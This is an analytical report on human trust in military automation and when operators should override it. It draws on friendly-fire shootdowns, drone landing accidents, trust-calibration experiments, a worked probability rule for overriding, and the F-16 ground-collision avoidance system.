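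Even so, the Navy's approach might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had about a minute to deal with a contact that did not answer. Under the same manual, sailors were to get friendly aircraft to look at such a contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short.

In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending.

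On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile, hours after an American attack on the Houthis in Yemen. The sailors on duty did not know that the identification system was not working. The two aviators ejected and survived. Navy investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available, and also criticised the crew's proficiency and the condition of the equipment.

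The comparison therefore shows that armed forces can choose how much their crews defer to a machine, but not which choice kills fewer people. Determining that would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often its crew correctly held fire. Those numbers can't be inferred from a few disasters spread over 36 years and two very different environments.

### Whether more trust would have helped

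Encouraging operators to trust automation does not always prevent losses, which suggests that distrust is not the main danger. Before 2003 the Army's culture among its Patriot crews, as Hawley describes it, already emphasised "trusting the system without question". More trust would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already believed what the computer showed them, but a reason to wait a few more seconds might have saved it.

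In the F/A-18 case, the effect of more trust in the automation depends partly on which account is right. It would have made the mistake more likely if an operator approved the shot without scrutiny, but would have made little difference to the order if the tactical director had lost track of the system's mode. Even then, trust could have done harm after launch, because Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and a crew that fully trusts the track has no reason to do so.

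A more trusting K-MAX crew would probably have waited at least as long before stepping in. Telling them exactly which winds the software could handle might have helped, but that would have meant trusting the software less in some winds.

The crew of the Vincennes seem to have misread or overlooked correct information from Aegis under stress. There is little sign that they saw it and disbelieved it, so encouraging them to trust the display would have helped only if it had made them look again. The case is still the best candidate for a disaster that more trust could have prevented. Aboard the Gettysburg, more trust in the identification system would have made things worse.

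Discouraging crews from trusting Patriot could also have done harm. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. People cannot calculate such intercepts by hand in time, so crews that did more of the work themselves might have let some missiles through. The crews were right to trust Patriot against ballistic missiles, but not to tell a descending Tornado from an anti-radiation missile.

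After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the new distrust might have done.

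## When an operator should override

Whether an operator should override depends on how likely the automation is to be wrong at that moment and how dangerous it is to take over. Crews have lost aircraft both by overriding automation that was working correctly and by leaving faulty automation alone, so it isn't safe either to always trust the automation or to take over whenever in doubt.

### Calibrated trust

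Researchers usually describe the two errors using Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 terms. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it properly or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without considering how well people can do the remaining work. Abuse can lead operators into either misuse or disuse.

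*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. They treat reliance as a behaviour, which can differ from trust because other things also affect what people do. An operator who trusts an autopilot may not have time to switch it on, for example. Heavy workload can lead people to use automation they distrust, according to earlier research reviewed in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022).

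Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities, the opposite of overtrust. The everyday word also covers well-founded doubts, such as those the WK031 crew had about their laser altimeters.

Trust that is calibrated on average also needs what Lee and See call resolution, meaning that it changes as the automation's capability changes. An operator who is almost equally confident in an autopilot that fails once in 1,000 landings and one that fails once in ten has poor resolution. Trust should also have specificity, meaning that it applies to a particular function under particular conditions, and the Patriot crews' trust lacked this.

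*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a further condition from this field, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who trusts a good autopilot because a friend helped build it may have the right level of trust by luck. The operator would probably trust the next version just as much, even if it were worse.

### A rule for overriding

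Calibrated trust tells an operator how likely the automation is to be wrong. Deciding what to do also requires some estimate of the consequences. Suppose an operator is watching a drone land itself and can either leave the automation alone or override it. Four probabilities matter:

- *p*: the chance that the automation is wrong, given what the operator sees
- *a*: the chance of a crash if the automation is wrong and the operator leaves it alone
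- *q1*: the chance of a crash if the operator overrides correct automation
- *q2*: the chance of a crash if the operator overrides wrong automation

To keep the algebra short, assume that correct automation never crashes when left alone. Then:

risk of leaving it alone = p × a

risk of overriding = p × q2 + (1 − p) × q1

Overriding is safer when its risk is lower, and rearranging that condition gives:

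p > q1 ÷ (q1 + a − q2)

This applies only if a is greater than q2. Otherwise taking over does not help even when the automation is wrong, so the operator should not override it.

In an invented example where a is 0.9, q1 is 0.2 and q2 is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9 − 0.3), or 0.25. The operator should override if the automation has more than a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

An operator can therefore be right to override automation that is probably working. Over 100 approaches on which p is 0.3, leaving the automation alone leads to 27 crashes, and overriding it every time leads to 23. But in 14 of those 23 crashes, the operator overrode automation that was correct. An inquiry into any of the 14 could truthfully report that the aircraft would have landed safely if the operator had done nothing, even though overriding was the better choice.

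The threshold also depends on the kind of override. Commanding a go-around is fairly safe for an aircraft that flies well, so q1 might be 0.01 and q2 0.05. With a still at 0.9, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent, so slight doubt is enough to justify going around. Cutting the engine at 40 feet, as WK050's pilot did, is the other extreme, with q1 close to 1.

### How much a surprise should count

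Operators often have to decide after the aircraft does something they did not expect. Suppose 1 approach in 200 has a fault, and the aircraft behaves surprisingly on 90 per cent of faulty approaches and 5 per cent of sound ones. It is tempting to conclude that a surprise makes a fault about 90 per cent likely. Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with how common faults were to begin with, gives a very different answer:

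p = (0.9 × 0.005) ÷ (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) = 0.083

Of 20,000 approaches, 100 are faulty, and 90 of those look surprising. Of the 19,900 sound approaches, 995 also look surprising. So only 90 of the 1,085 surprising approaches, or about 8 per cent, have a fault.

That is well below the 25 per cent threshold, so surprise alone does not justify taking over. If operators overrode the automation on all 1,085 approaches, 226 would end in a crash, compared with 81 if they left it alone.

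The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as this table shows:

| Change to the example | p after a surprise | Threshold | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 25% | Leave it alone |
| 1 approach in 20 is faulty | 49% | 25% | Override |
| Only 1% of sound approaches look surprising | 31% | 25% | Override |
| The operator is better at landing by hand (q1 = 0.05, q2 = 0.1) | 8% | 6% | Override |
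| The override is a go-around (q1 = 0.01, q2 = 0.05) | 8% | 1% | Override |
| Most faults are survivable (a = 0.4) | 8% | 67% | Leave it alone |

With everything else as in the original example, overriding becomes the better choice if more than 1 approach in 55 is faulty, or if fewer than about 1.4 per cent of sound approaches look surprising. Better displays or training might reduce surprises that far, because an operator who understands why the aircraft has lowered its nose will not be surprised by it.

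The fault rate can vary greatly with conditions, so Lee and See's specificity matters. Suppose 1 approach in 25 is in low cloud, where 1 in 10 is faulty, compared with about 1 in 1,000 elsewhere. The average is still 1 in 200, but p is 67 per cent after a surprise in low cloud and about 2 per cent after the same surprise in clear air. An operator who knew only the average would make the wrong choice in cloud.

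A second sign can also change the answer. If it is at least four times as likely on a faulty approach as on a sound one, it raises p from 8 per cent to above the threshold. This calculation assumes the two signs are independent. A second airspeed probe in the same rain, for example, adds much less.

### Limits of the rule

Real operators have a third option, which is to wait. Waiting may improve their estimate of p, but the aircraft keeps descending, so q2 rises because there is less height to recover in. On a satellite link, the picture may already be a second old. In practice, an operator may need to override before being sure enough to satisfy the rule, because by the time they are sure, it will be too late.

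The rule also treats all crashes as equally bad. If the automation is flying towards a village and the operator can steer for the sea, the probability of each crash must be multiplied by the harm it would do. If a crash under automatic control would be ten times as harmful as one after an override, the threshold in the original example drops from 25 to about 2 per cent, so an 8 per cent chance of a fault would justify taking over.

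An operator's own interests may discourage them from overriding. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. If an operator expects twice as much blame for a crash after an override as for one after doing nothing, their threshold for overriding rises to 57 per cent. An air force that wanted them to act at 25 per cent would then lose aircraft because they waited too long, even if their trust in the automation were perfectly calibrated.

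Operators don't know these numbers, which is probably the most serious practical problem. A manufacturer may be able to estimate the fault rate from flight records, but estimating q1 requires deliberately overriding sound automation many times, which is sensible only in a simulator. The rule is more useful for planning training and procedures than for calculating what to do during an approach.

### Giving operators the right statistic

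People find Bayes' rule difficult even when they have all the numbers. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95 per cent of bags that contain a threat and 95 per cent of bags that don't. If 1 bag in 100 contains a threat, only 16 per cent of alarms are true. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse of automation, and blame designers who set alarms without considering how rare the danger is.

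Du and colleagues tested whether better information would help. Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for a person in four photographs. Each trial lasted ten seconds. They could see only one task at a time, and an imperfect detector called out "Danger" when it recognised a threat.

Some participants learned the detector's hit rate (how often it sounded when there was a threat) and how often it correctly stayed silent. Others learned its predictive values (how often an alarm meant a real threat, and how often silence meant there was none) or its overall accuracy. People who learned the predictive values or overall accuracy relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who learned the hit rate.

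For the drone in the example, this suggests telling crews that 8 per cent of surprising approaches have a fault. It is also true that 90 per cent of faulty approaches look surprising, but crews given that figure could wrongly conclude that a surprising approach is probably faulty.

### After one visible mistake

People can lose trust in automation quickly after seeing it fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played a business-school admissions officer. Some saw how well a statistical model predicted 15 past applicants' success, and some did not. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

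Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In all five of their studies, the forecasting model was more accurate than the human forecasters. Yet participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human.

Losing trust after a failure can be reasonable. How much one fault should change an operator's mind depends on how much they already know. If the estimate of 1 fault in 200 approaches comes from watching 200 approaches, a fault on the next one raises it to 2 in 201. The probability p that a future surprise means a fault then rises from 8 to about 15 per cent, which is still below the threshold. If the same estimate is little more than a guess, worth only 20 approaches of experience, one fault raises it to about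 1 in 19. p after a future surprise is then 50 per cent, and overriding is the safer choice. One crash should therefore reduce an operator's confidence in a new autopilot like the YFQ-42A's much more than in one with millions of flight hours.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a ground robot first succeeded at construction tasks and then failed by design. The average trust score fell by 19.5 points after a failed delivery and by 20.1 points after failure in another task. The robot then made a sad face and apologised, which restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the other. This recovery is a little worrying, because an apology is not evidence that the robot will do better next time.

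The order of failures may also matter. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) compared a robot freezing, which participants often dismissed as a pause for processing, with more serious mistakes in grasping and planning. Trust fell more sharply when a failure followed a mild one than when it followed a severe one. The study's explanation is that people expect the robot to be fairly stable after a mild failure. Part of the effect could also be that trust is already lower after a severe failure, so it can't fall as much. Either way, an autopilot's last few flights might affect an operator's trust more than its whole record.

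### Army drone operators

The experiment closest to real drone crews came from the U.S. Army's aeromedical laboratory. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, recruited 22 qualified operators of the Shadow or Gray Eagle. In an hour-long simulated mission, each operator used a Gray Eagle's camera to search a busy civilian area for a target. The operators also had to confirm or reject an aid's reports of possible enemy armoured vehicles. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for 11 operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other 11.

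Scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ between the groups, but on single questions, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and agreed more strongly that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The gap in trust was largest among the most fatigued operators, at 5.02 points, compared with 0.41 among the least fatigued. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people have less energy to check an unreliable aid.

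This is weak evidence that operators adjust their trust to reliability. The researchers had planned for 34 participants, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment. They had expected a difference of about one standard deviation between the groups and found less than a fifth of that. Splitting 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in an average group, so a couple of unusual operators could have produced the fatigue result. Wilson and colleagues concluded that their method of changing trust did not work without modification.

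The questionnaires may be part of the problem. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research asks people for a general rating of trust, whereas calibration is about how well trust matches capability. General attitudes can also be misleading. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high for complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while others detected 18.7 per cent.

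*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people using AI to detect cyberattacks on drones, records each operator's decision before and after they see the AI's advice. Researchers can then distinguish an operator who corrects a mistake from one who abandons a correct judgment.

Wilson and colleagues also give an example of disuse from the field. They write that some Army operators reject the Shadow's "highly reliable" automatic landing and land manually, which involves a complicated checklist and more chances for error. This is a good example if the system is that reliable, but landing-system failures accounted for a quarter of the Shadow accidents in Williams's 2004 study. An operator who learned to distrust the system then may have been right to do so at the time and not have updated since.

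### Friend or enemy

The largest experiment on military use of AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

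How often people switched after AI advice varied with their background in AI, measured by their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Switching does not by itself show overtrust, however. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice from an algorithm they are told has been extensively tested. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

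Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Cadets also switched answers almost twice as often when they heard the advice came from a well-tested source, as well-calibrated people should.

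The study reports no such advantage in accepting good advice. It classifies 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct advice, and concludes that rejecting good advice was much more common than following bad advice. Both figures are probably too high, which weakens what would otherwise be important evidence of widespread disuse. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count nearly all of them, including rounds in which the cadet kept a first answer that the AI had confirmed, which is not a rejection of advice.

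Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The lower rate of following bad advice is more convincing because it remained after they adjusted for practice scores and other differences. However, they can't show that military training caused it, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

### From the laboratory to the control station

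Participants in these experiments accepted or rejected advice, chose between forecasts or rated a robot. None had to take control of an aircraft from its autopilot. A person loses nothing by ignoring a wrong suggestion, but an operator who cancels a landing still has to get the aircraft down. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people estimate p than of whether they make good decisions when q1 and q2 matter.

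The participants often differ from military crews too. Lee and See cite research in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, so studies of students may underestimate how much real crews rely on it. Rebensky and colleagues analysed results from 41 people in a simulation with several drones, and more than half of them had never flown a drone. The researchers excluded six people with unusually high or low scores for trust or distrust. This is common when measuring an average, but an operator with extreme distrust may be the one who overrides a sound autopilot.

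Faults are also far more common in experiments. Wilson and colleagues' aids were wrong 10 or 30 per cent of the time, and the AI in the aircraft-identification tests was wrong about half the time. At 1 fault in 200 approaches, an operator who supervised two landings a week would see a fault about every two years. An hour in a simulator with frequent faults can't show how people would react to their first fault in two years.

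The findings that people neglect base rates and lose trust after visible failures probably apply to crews, because they fit what is known about false alarms in working systems. But an air force could not use the specific figures, such as a 25 per cent switching rate among the public or a 20-point fall in trust in a construction robot, to predict how many of its operators will wrongly override a landing.

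## What the record implies for human-machine teams

No operator will judge every unexpected event correctly, so armed forces also try to make safe flight depend less on operators' judgment. They can automate the tasks people do badly, show crews what the aircraft is doing, restrict dangerous overrides, train crews for automatic aborts, or build automation that pilots have good reason to accept. Only the last approach has a documented record of saving aircraft, all of which had pilots on board.

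### Letting the aircraft land itself

In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of weapons buying, criticised the Air Force for landing Predators by hand when the Army's drones landed themselves. According to Pentagon figures in Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, the Air Force had acquired 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps. Officials attributed 36 per cent of those losses to human error, and 15 per cent of the accidents happened during landing.

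If the 15 per cent applies to the 65 lost aircraft, about ten crashed on landing, and a perfect automatic landing system could have saved only those. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Young expected automatic landing and better ground stations to cut Predator losses by 25 per cent. That would be about 16 of the 65, so better ground stations would have to save at least six. A Pentagon spokesman said that ground-station problems lay behind many of the human-error accidents, and that the department had no Army data for comparison.

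The Army's system tracks the aircraft with a small radar beside the runway and a transponder on board, and software sends speed, pitch and roll commands to keep it on the glide slope. If a gust pushes the aircraft too far off, it goes around and tries again. Russ Walker, a vice-president at the Shadow's manufacturer, told Route Fifty that the system had handled more than 100,000 missions and that he remembered it causing very few landing incidents. Landing-system failures accounted for a quarter of Shadow accidents in Williams's early figures, but those figures included only 24 Shadow accidents, so both accounts can be true.

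The fleets differ in much more than how they land:

| | Predator (Air Force) | Gray Eagle (Army) | Shadow (Army) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | By hand | Automatic | Automatic |
| Operators | Officers trained on crewed aircraft | Soldiers, often with no pilot training | Soldiers, often with no pilot training |
| Link during the mission | Satellite | Satellite when beyond the horizon | Direct radio |
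| Available figure | About 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours (undated) | 15.5 mishaps per 100,000 hours in 2017 | 40% of mishaps due to human error, fiscal 2019–2021 |

The Gray Eagle's accident rate appears to be more than twice the Predator's, but it probably includes less costly accidents. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) lists 47 Gray Eagle mishaps from 2013 to 2017 alone, but only 35 Class A mishaps in total. The Gray Eagle already landed itself when these 35 mishaps happened, but at least 11 of them appeared to involve engine problems, seven a lost link, four uncommanded activity, three a crash into a mountain and two an aircraft that ran out of fuel while circling.

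A fleet's age also affects its mishap rate, which generally falls as the type accumulates flight hours. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, criticise an earlier comparison of the Predator's rate of 14.2 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours with a rate of 1.6 for the A-10, a crewed attack aircraft. By the end of the period compared, the Predator fleet had flown 140,735 hours and the A-10 fleet about 4.35 million. A young Gray Eagle fleet would likewise probably look worse than an older Predator fleet, even if both landed equally well.

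Crew training also differed, as The Register (2009) describes, and crosswinds made the Predator harder to land. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the Air Force wing at Kandahar, Afghanistan, told Route Fifty that a Predator was so light at the end of a mission that landing it in a crosswind was like flying "a paper airplane". He said crews there could not switch to a runway facing into the wind because there wasn't one.

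Satellite delay may explain some of the Predator's landing accidents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the delay was a leading contributor to accidents when operators in the United States landed aircraft overseas, and the Air Force reduced accidents by moving landing crews to the airfields, a change that did not require automatic landing.

Accident rates per flight hour also do not account for how often each aircraft lands. Suppose one drone flies 20-hour missions and another flies five-hour missions, and both crash on one landing in 2,500. In 100,000 hours, the first lands 5,000 times and crashes twice, while the second lands 20,000 times and crashes eight times.

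The Reaper should provide a fairer test, because the same type has flown with and without automatic landing. The Air Force finished development testing of the system in October 2020, including landings in heavy crosswinds and after the aircraft lost its control link (U.S. Air Force, *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*). Operational test pilots first used it in February 2021 (Rio Rosado, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*), and an attack squadron began using it that August (Bernard, *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*). The public Reaper averages quoted earlier end with fiscal 2021, which is too soon to show whether landing accidents fell.

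Rob Walker, a marketing director at General Atomics, told FlightGlobal that automation had been proved to reduce the risk of human error. He also said that most aircraft mishaps occur during take-off or landing. The Predator fits that pattern only if its take-offs were far more dangerous than its landings.

Reaper students now use the automatic system to land by satellite, although a human crew must still supervise, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. Landing by satellite reduces the need for a separate crew at the airfield. But an operator who took manual control just above the runway would face the same delay that caused trouble for the Predator, so commanding a go-around would usually be safer.

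Automatic landing probably prevents some crashes, especially those caused by delay or poor hand flying. It also creates new ways to crash, as happened with Watchkeeper, and the public figures are too poor to show the net effect.

### Showing what the aircraft is doing

Clearer displays are meant to prevent overrides caused by confusion. When WK006 aborted its landings, its crew saw "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which identified a timer but not the problem. A message such as "Landing aborted: touchdown detected at 325 feet" would have made the software's mistake obvious. If WK050's pilot thought the aircraft was still on the runway, a large "GOING AROUND, CLIMBING" message might have saved it.

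*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, provides some experimental evidence on the problems unclear automation causes. In a flight simulator, 28 people with an average age of 23 each played an intelligence analyst looking for armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. One version of the automated pilot followed waypoints, and the analyst had to steer it around the enemy ships' weapons. The other avoided the danger zones by itself.

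The avoidance software used a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the aircraft may approach a boundary. In a simple form:

permitted closing speed = k × distance to the boundary

If k were 0.02 per second, the aircraft could close at up to 100 metres per second when it was 5 kilometres from the zone, 20 metres per second at 1 kilometre, and not at all at the edge. The software looks for the smallest change to the planned flight that satisfies this rule for every ship at once. If danger zones overlap or ships close in from several sides, there may be no such change.

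When the calculation failed, the automated pilot gave no warning and kept flying towards the danger zone. Participants who did not steer away took damage. Automatic avoidance still reduced damage overall when there were many ships, but people who saw it fail said they trusted it less afterwards.

Participants complained about the lack of transparency, but no version in the experiment announced its failures. The experiment therefore shows the harm a silent failure can do, but not how much a warning would help. Agbeyibor and colleagues also found that, with many ships, 70.3 per cent of participants answered a question about the situation correctly in the waypoint version and 44.4 per cent in the avoidance version. However, one question was about the number of red targets and the other about which quarter of the area had the fewest ships, so the second may simply have been harder.

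A clear display can still present a wrong calculation. WK031's landing system indicated that the aircraft was on the ground when it was 10 to 15 feet up. Showing satellite height beside the "on ground" status would have exposed WK006's error of more than 300 feet, but it might not have helped WK031's crew, because satellite height can be off by several metres.

### Restricting overrides

WK006's crew had to cancel 20 checks to stop one timer from aborting the landing. A separate override for the timer would probably have saved the aircraft, because it would still have aborted the landing when its laser altimeters later disagreed.

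WK050's designers could have required a second key press to cut the engine while the aircraft was climbing under power. The extra second might have given the pilot enough time to notice the climb.

The main objection is that an override may be the last defence when the software is wrong. K-MAX could not recover from the tailwind without human help, and WK042 repeatedly failed to carry out its crew's commands because of false airspeed readings. Without a working override, operators may have to destroy the aircraft. Route Fifty reports that in September 2009 the Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan because it had lost control of the aircraft, which had not gone into its failsafe mode.

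A guard can also have the same fault it is supposed to protect against. WK050's computer had not registered the landing. A guard that relied on the same status would have treated the aircraft as airborne and resisted an engine cut while it was still rolling along the runway, when stopping the engine might have been sensible.

In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, overrides prevented 20 crashes and caused five. A guard that blocked four of the harmful overrides and two of the useful ones would save two aircraft overall. If it blocked five of the useful ones instead of two, the fleet would lose one more aircraft than it would without the guard.

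Guards are best suited to actions that an operator cannot undo. An abort command should stay easy to use, because a mistaken go-around usually wastes only time and fuel. Cutting the engine needs more protection, with a quick override in case of fire or a runaway on the ground. These recommendations come from individual crashes, and trials with crews would be needed to show whether such guards reduce losses.

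### Training people when not to act

Training that taught crews only to trust the automation would help the WK050 crew, who needed to leave it alone, but harm the K-MAX crew, who needed to intervene sooner.

Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, review what training for manned-unmanned teams should cover. They cite earlier research in which operators did not fully understand automation, could not apply classroom lessons in the aircraft, or were surprised by a change of mode. They recommend teaching people how a system works as well as letting them use it. They also repeat a warning from 1983 that when automation fails, people must do the hardest part of the job with skills they have had little chance to practise.

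Anania and colleagues also list 2012 recommendations from the Defense Science Board, including training techniques that "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". The Patriot shootdowns showed that building trust is a poor goal on its own.

Instructors running an exercise on automatic aborts should score needless overrides and missed faults separately. Suppose a crew flies 20 simulated approaches. Five are uneventful, 12 include a surprising but correct action, such as a go-around, and three have a real fault. A crew that never intervenes makes the right choice 17 times, while one that overrides every surprise is right only eight times. A single score would reward the passive crew even though it missed every fault. Instructors should also explain that real faults are much rarer than in the exercise.

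Anania and colleagues wrote a review and did not test whether practising automatic aborts prevents crashes. Training also depends on someone understanding the system. No instructor could have properly explained WK006's touchdown logic, because neither the ministry nor the manufacturer fully understood it. Skills can fade when crews fly less, which may partly explain the rise in human error that Koch found among Shadow crews.

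### How F-16 pilots came to accept an automatic rescue

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System was designed to prevent crashes in which a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot flies an undamaged fighter into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The software compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

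Its designers made it wait until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. A system that pulled up early would spoil attacks and give pilots a reason to switch it off. According to a U.S. Air Force account of the requirements, the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

The last moment depends mainly on speed and dive angle. Ignoring changes in speed during the recovery, the height needed is roughly:

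height = (speed × sin(dive angle) × delay) + (speed² ÷ 4g) × (1 − cos(dive angle))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the height lost while the aircraft rolls level, and the second is the height lost in the pull-up. The factor is 4 because gravity cancels about one g of the five-g pull-up. At 250 metres per second, with an assumed delay of 1.5 seconds, recovering from a 30-degree dive takes about 400 metres (1,300 feet) of height, and from a 60-degree dive about 1,120 metres (3,700 feet).

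A "last-moment" rescue can therefore begin quite high up. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two rescues in 2020 in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots had lost consciousness during hard manoeuvres. They woke during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have pulled up too late on their own.

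Pilots had resisted the system for years. Brill and colleagues credit their later acceptance to the system's design and to extensive interviews and surveys of pilots. Visible results also helped. The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two other F-16 pilots died that November and December, early in the refit, when they flew into the ground or sea.

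Lockheed Martin now credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, up from ten aircraft and 11 pilots in 2021. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the difference may just be that the laboratory's is older. People also disagree about what counts as a save. The EurAsian Times describes three incidents, at least one involving an F-22, that the Air Force Safety Center credited to the software as saves. Lockheed Martin accepted only one of them.

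The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these ground collisions. If such collisions cause 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, the system could prevent about 73 per cent of all F-16 deaths. The laboratory's estimate is not independent, because it helped to develop the system, but the individual rescues are strong evidence that the system works.

Drone crews can learn from the way engineers earned pilots' trust, although the figures do not apply to drones. An unconscious F-16 pilot can do nothing, whereas a drone operator is usually awake and may have better information than the aircraft. Automation that acts at the last moment also needs accurate data, which WK042's stall protection did not have.

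### Supervising a drone wingman

Existing procedures usually treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) argues that this approach will not work for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because their mission software is supposed to find solutions that people did not anticipate. Search, an Air Force major, was the service's first pilot to operate one of these aircraft, a YFQ-42A. An autopilot miscalculation later caused a YFQ-42A to crash in April 2026.

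In autumn 2025, the software that the different types share made its first live flight on one of these aircraft. It had to hold a height and speed while staying inside an area on a map. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded a planned heading to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision.

Search calls for a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. The manual would grade tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may not match how hard they are for a person. Someone who can patrol a rectangle can easily patrol the same area with one corner missing, but software trained on rectangles may behave differently. Simulations would estimate how reliable the software was at each task, and operators would compare the conditions in training with those they expected that day.

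The manual would also account for how much attention the operator could spare. Search suggests that a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send a command only once every five minutes. At 250 metres per second, a wingman would travel 75 kilometres between commands.

An operator's surprise is a weaker sign of trouble when the software often makes sound choices that people don't expect. In the earlier landing example, a surprising approach had an 8 per cent chance of involving a fault. If 30 per cent of sound approaches looked surprising instead of 5 per cent, that chance would fall to about 1.5 per cent. Operators who overrode every surprising approach would then mostly be interrupting sound ones.

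However, the surprise in Search's example was a mistake, and overriding it was easy and safe, so the flight supports keeping simple overrides at least as well as it supports tolerating surprises. Operators may also see cleverness that is not there. In the experiment by Agbeyibor and colleagues, two people unfamiliar with AI interpreted the automated pilot's movements as deliberate steps towards its own goals or as suggestions to them.

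A more practical rule would base intervention on set limits rather than on the aircraft's methods. An operator could let a wingman take an unexpected route as long as it stayed inside its area, kept a safe distance from other aircraft and had enough fuel to return. Breaking any of those limits would justify intervening, regardless of the plan's merits.

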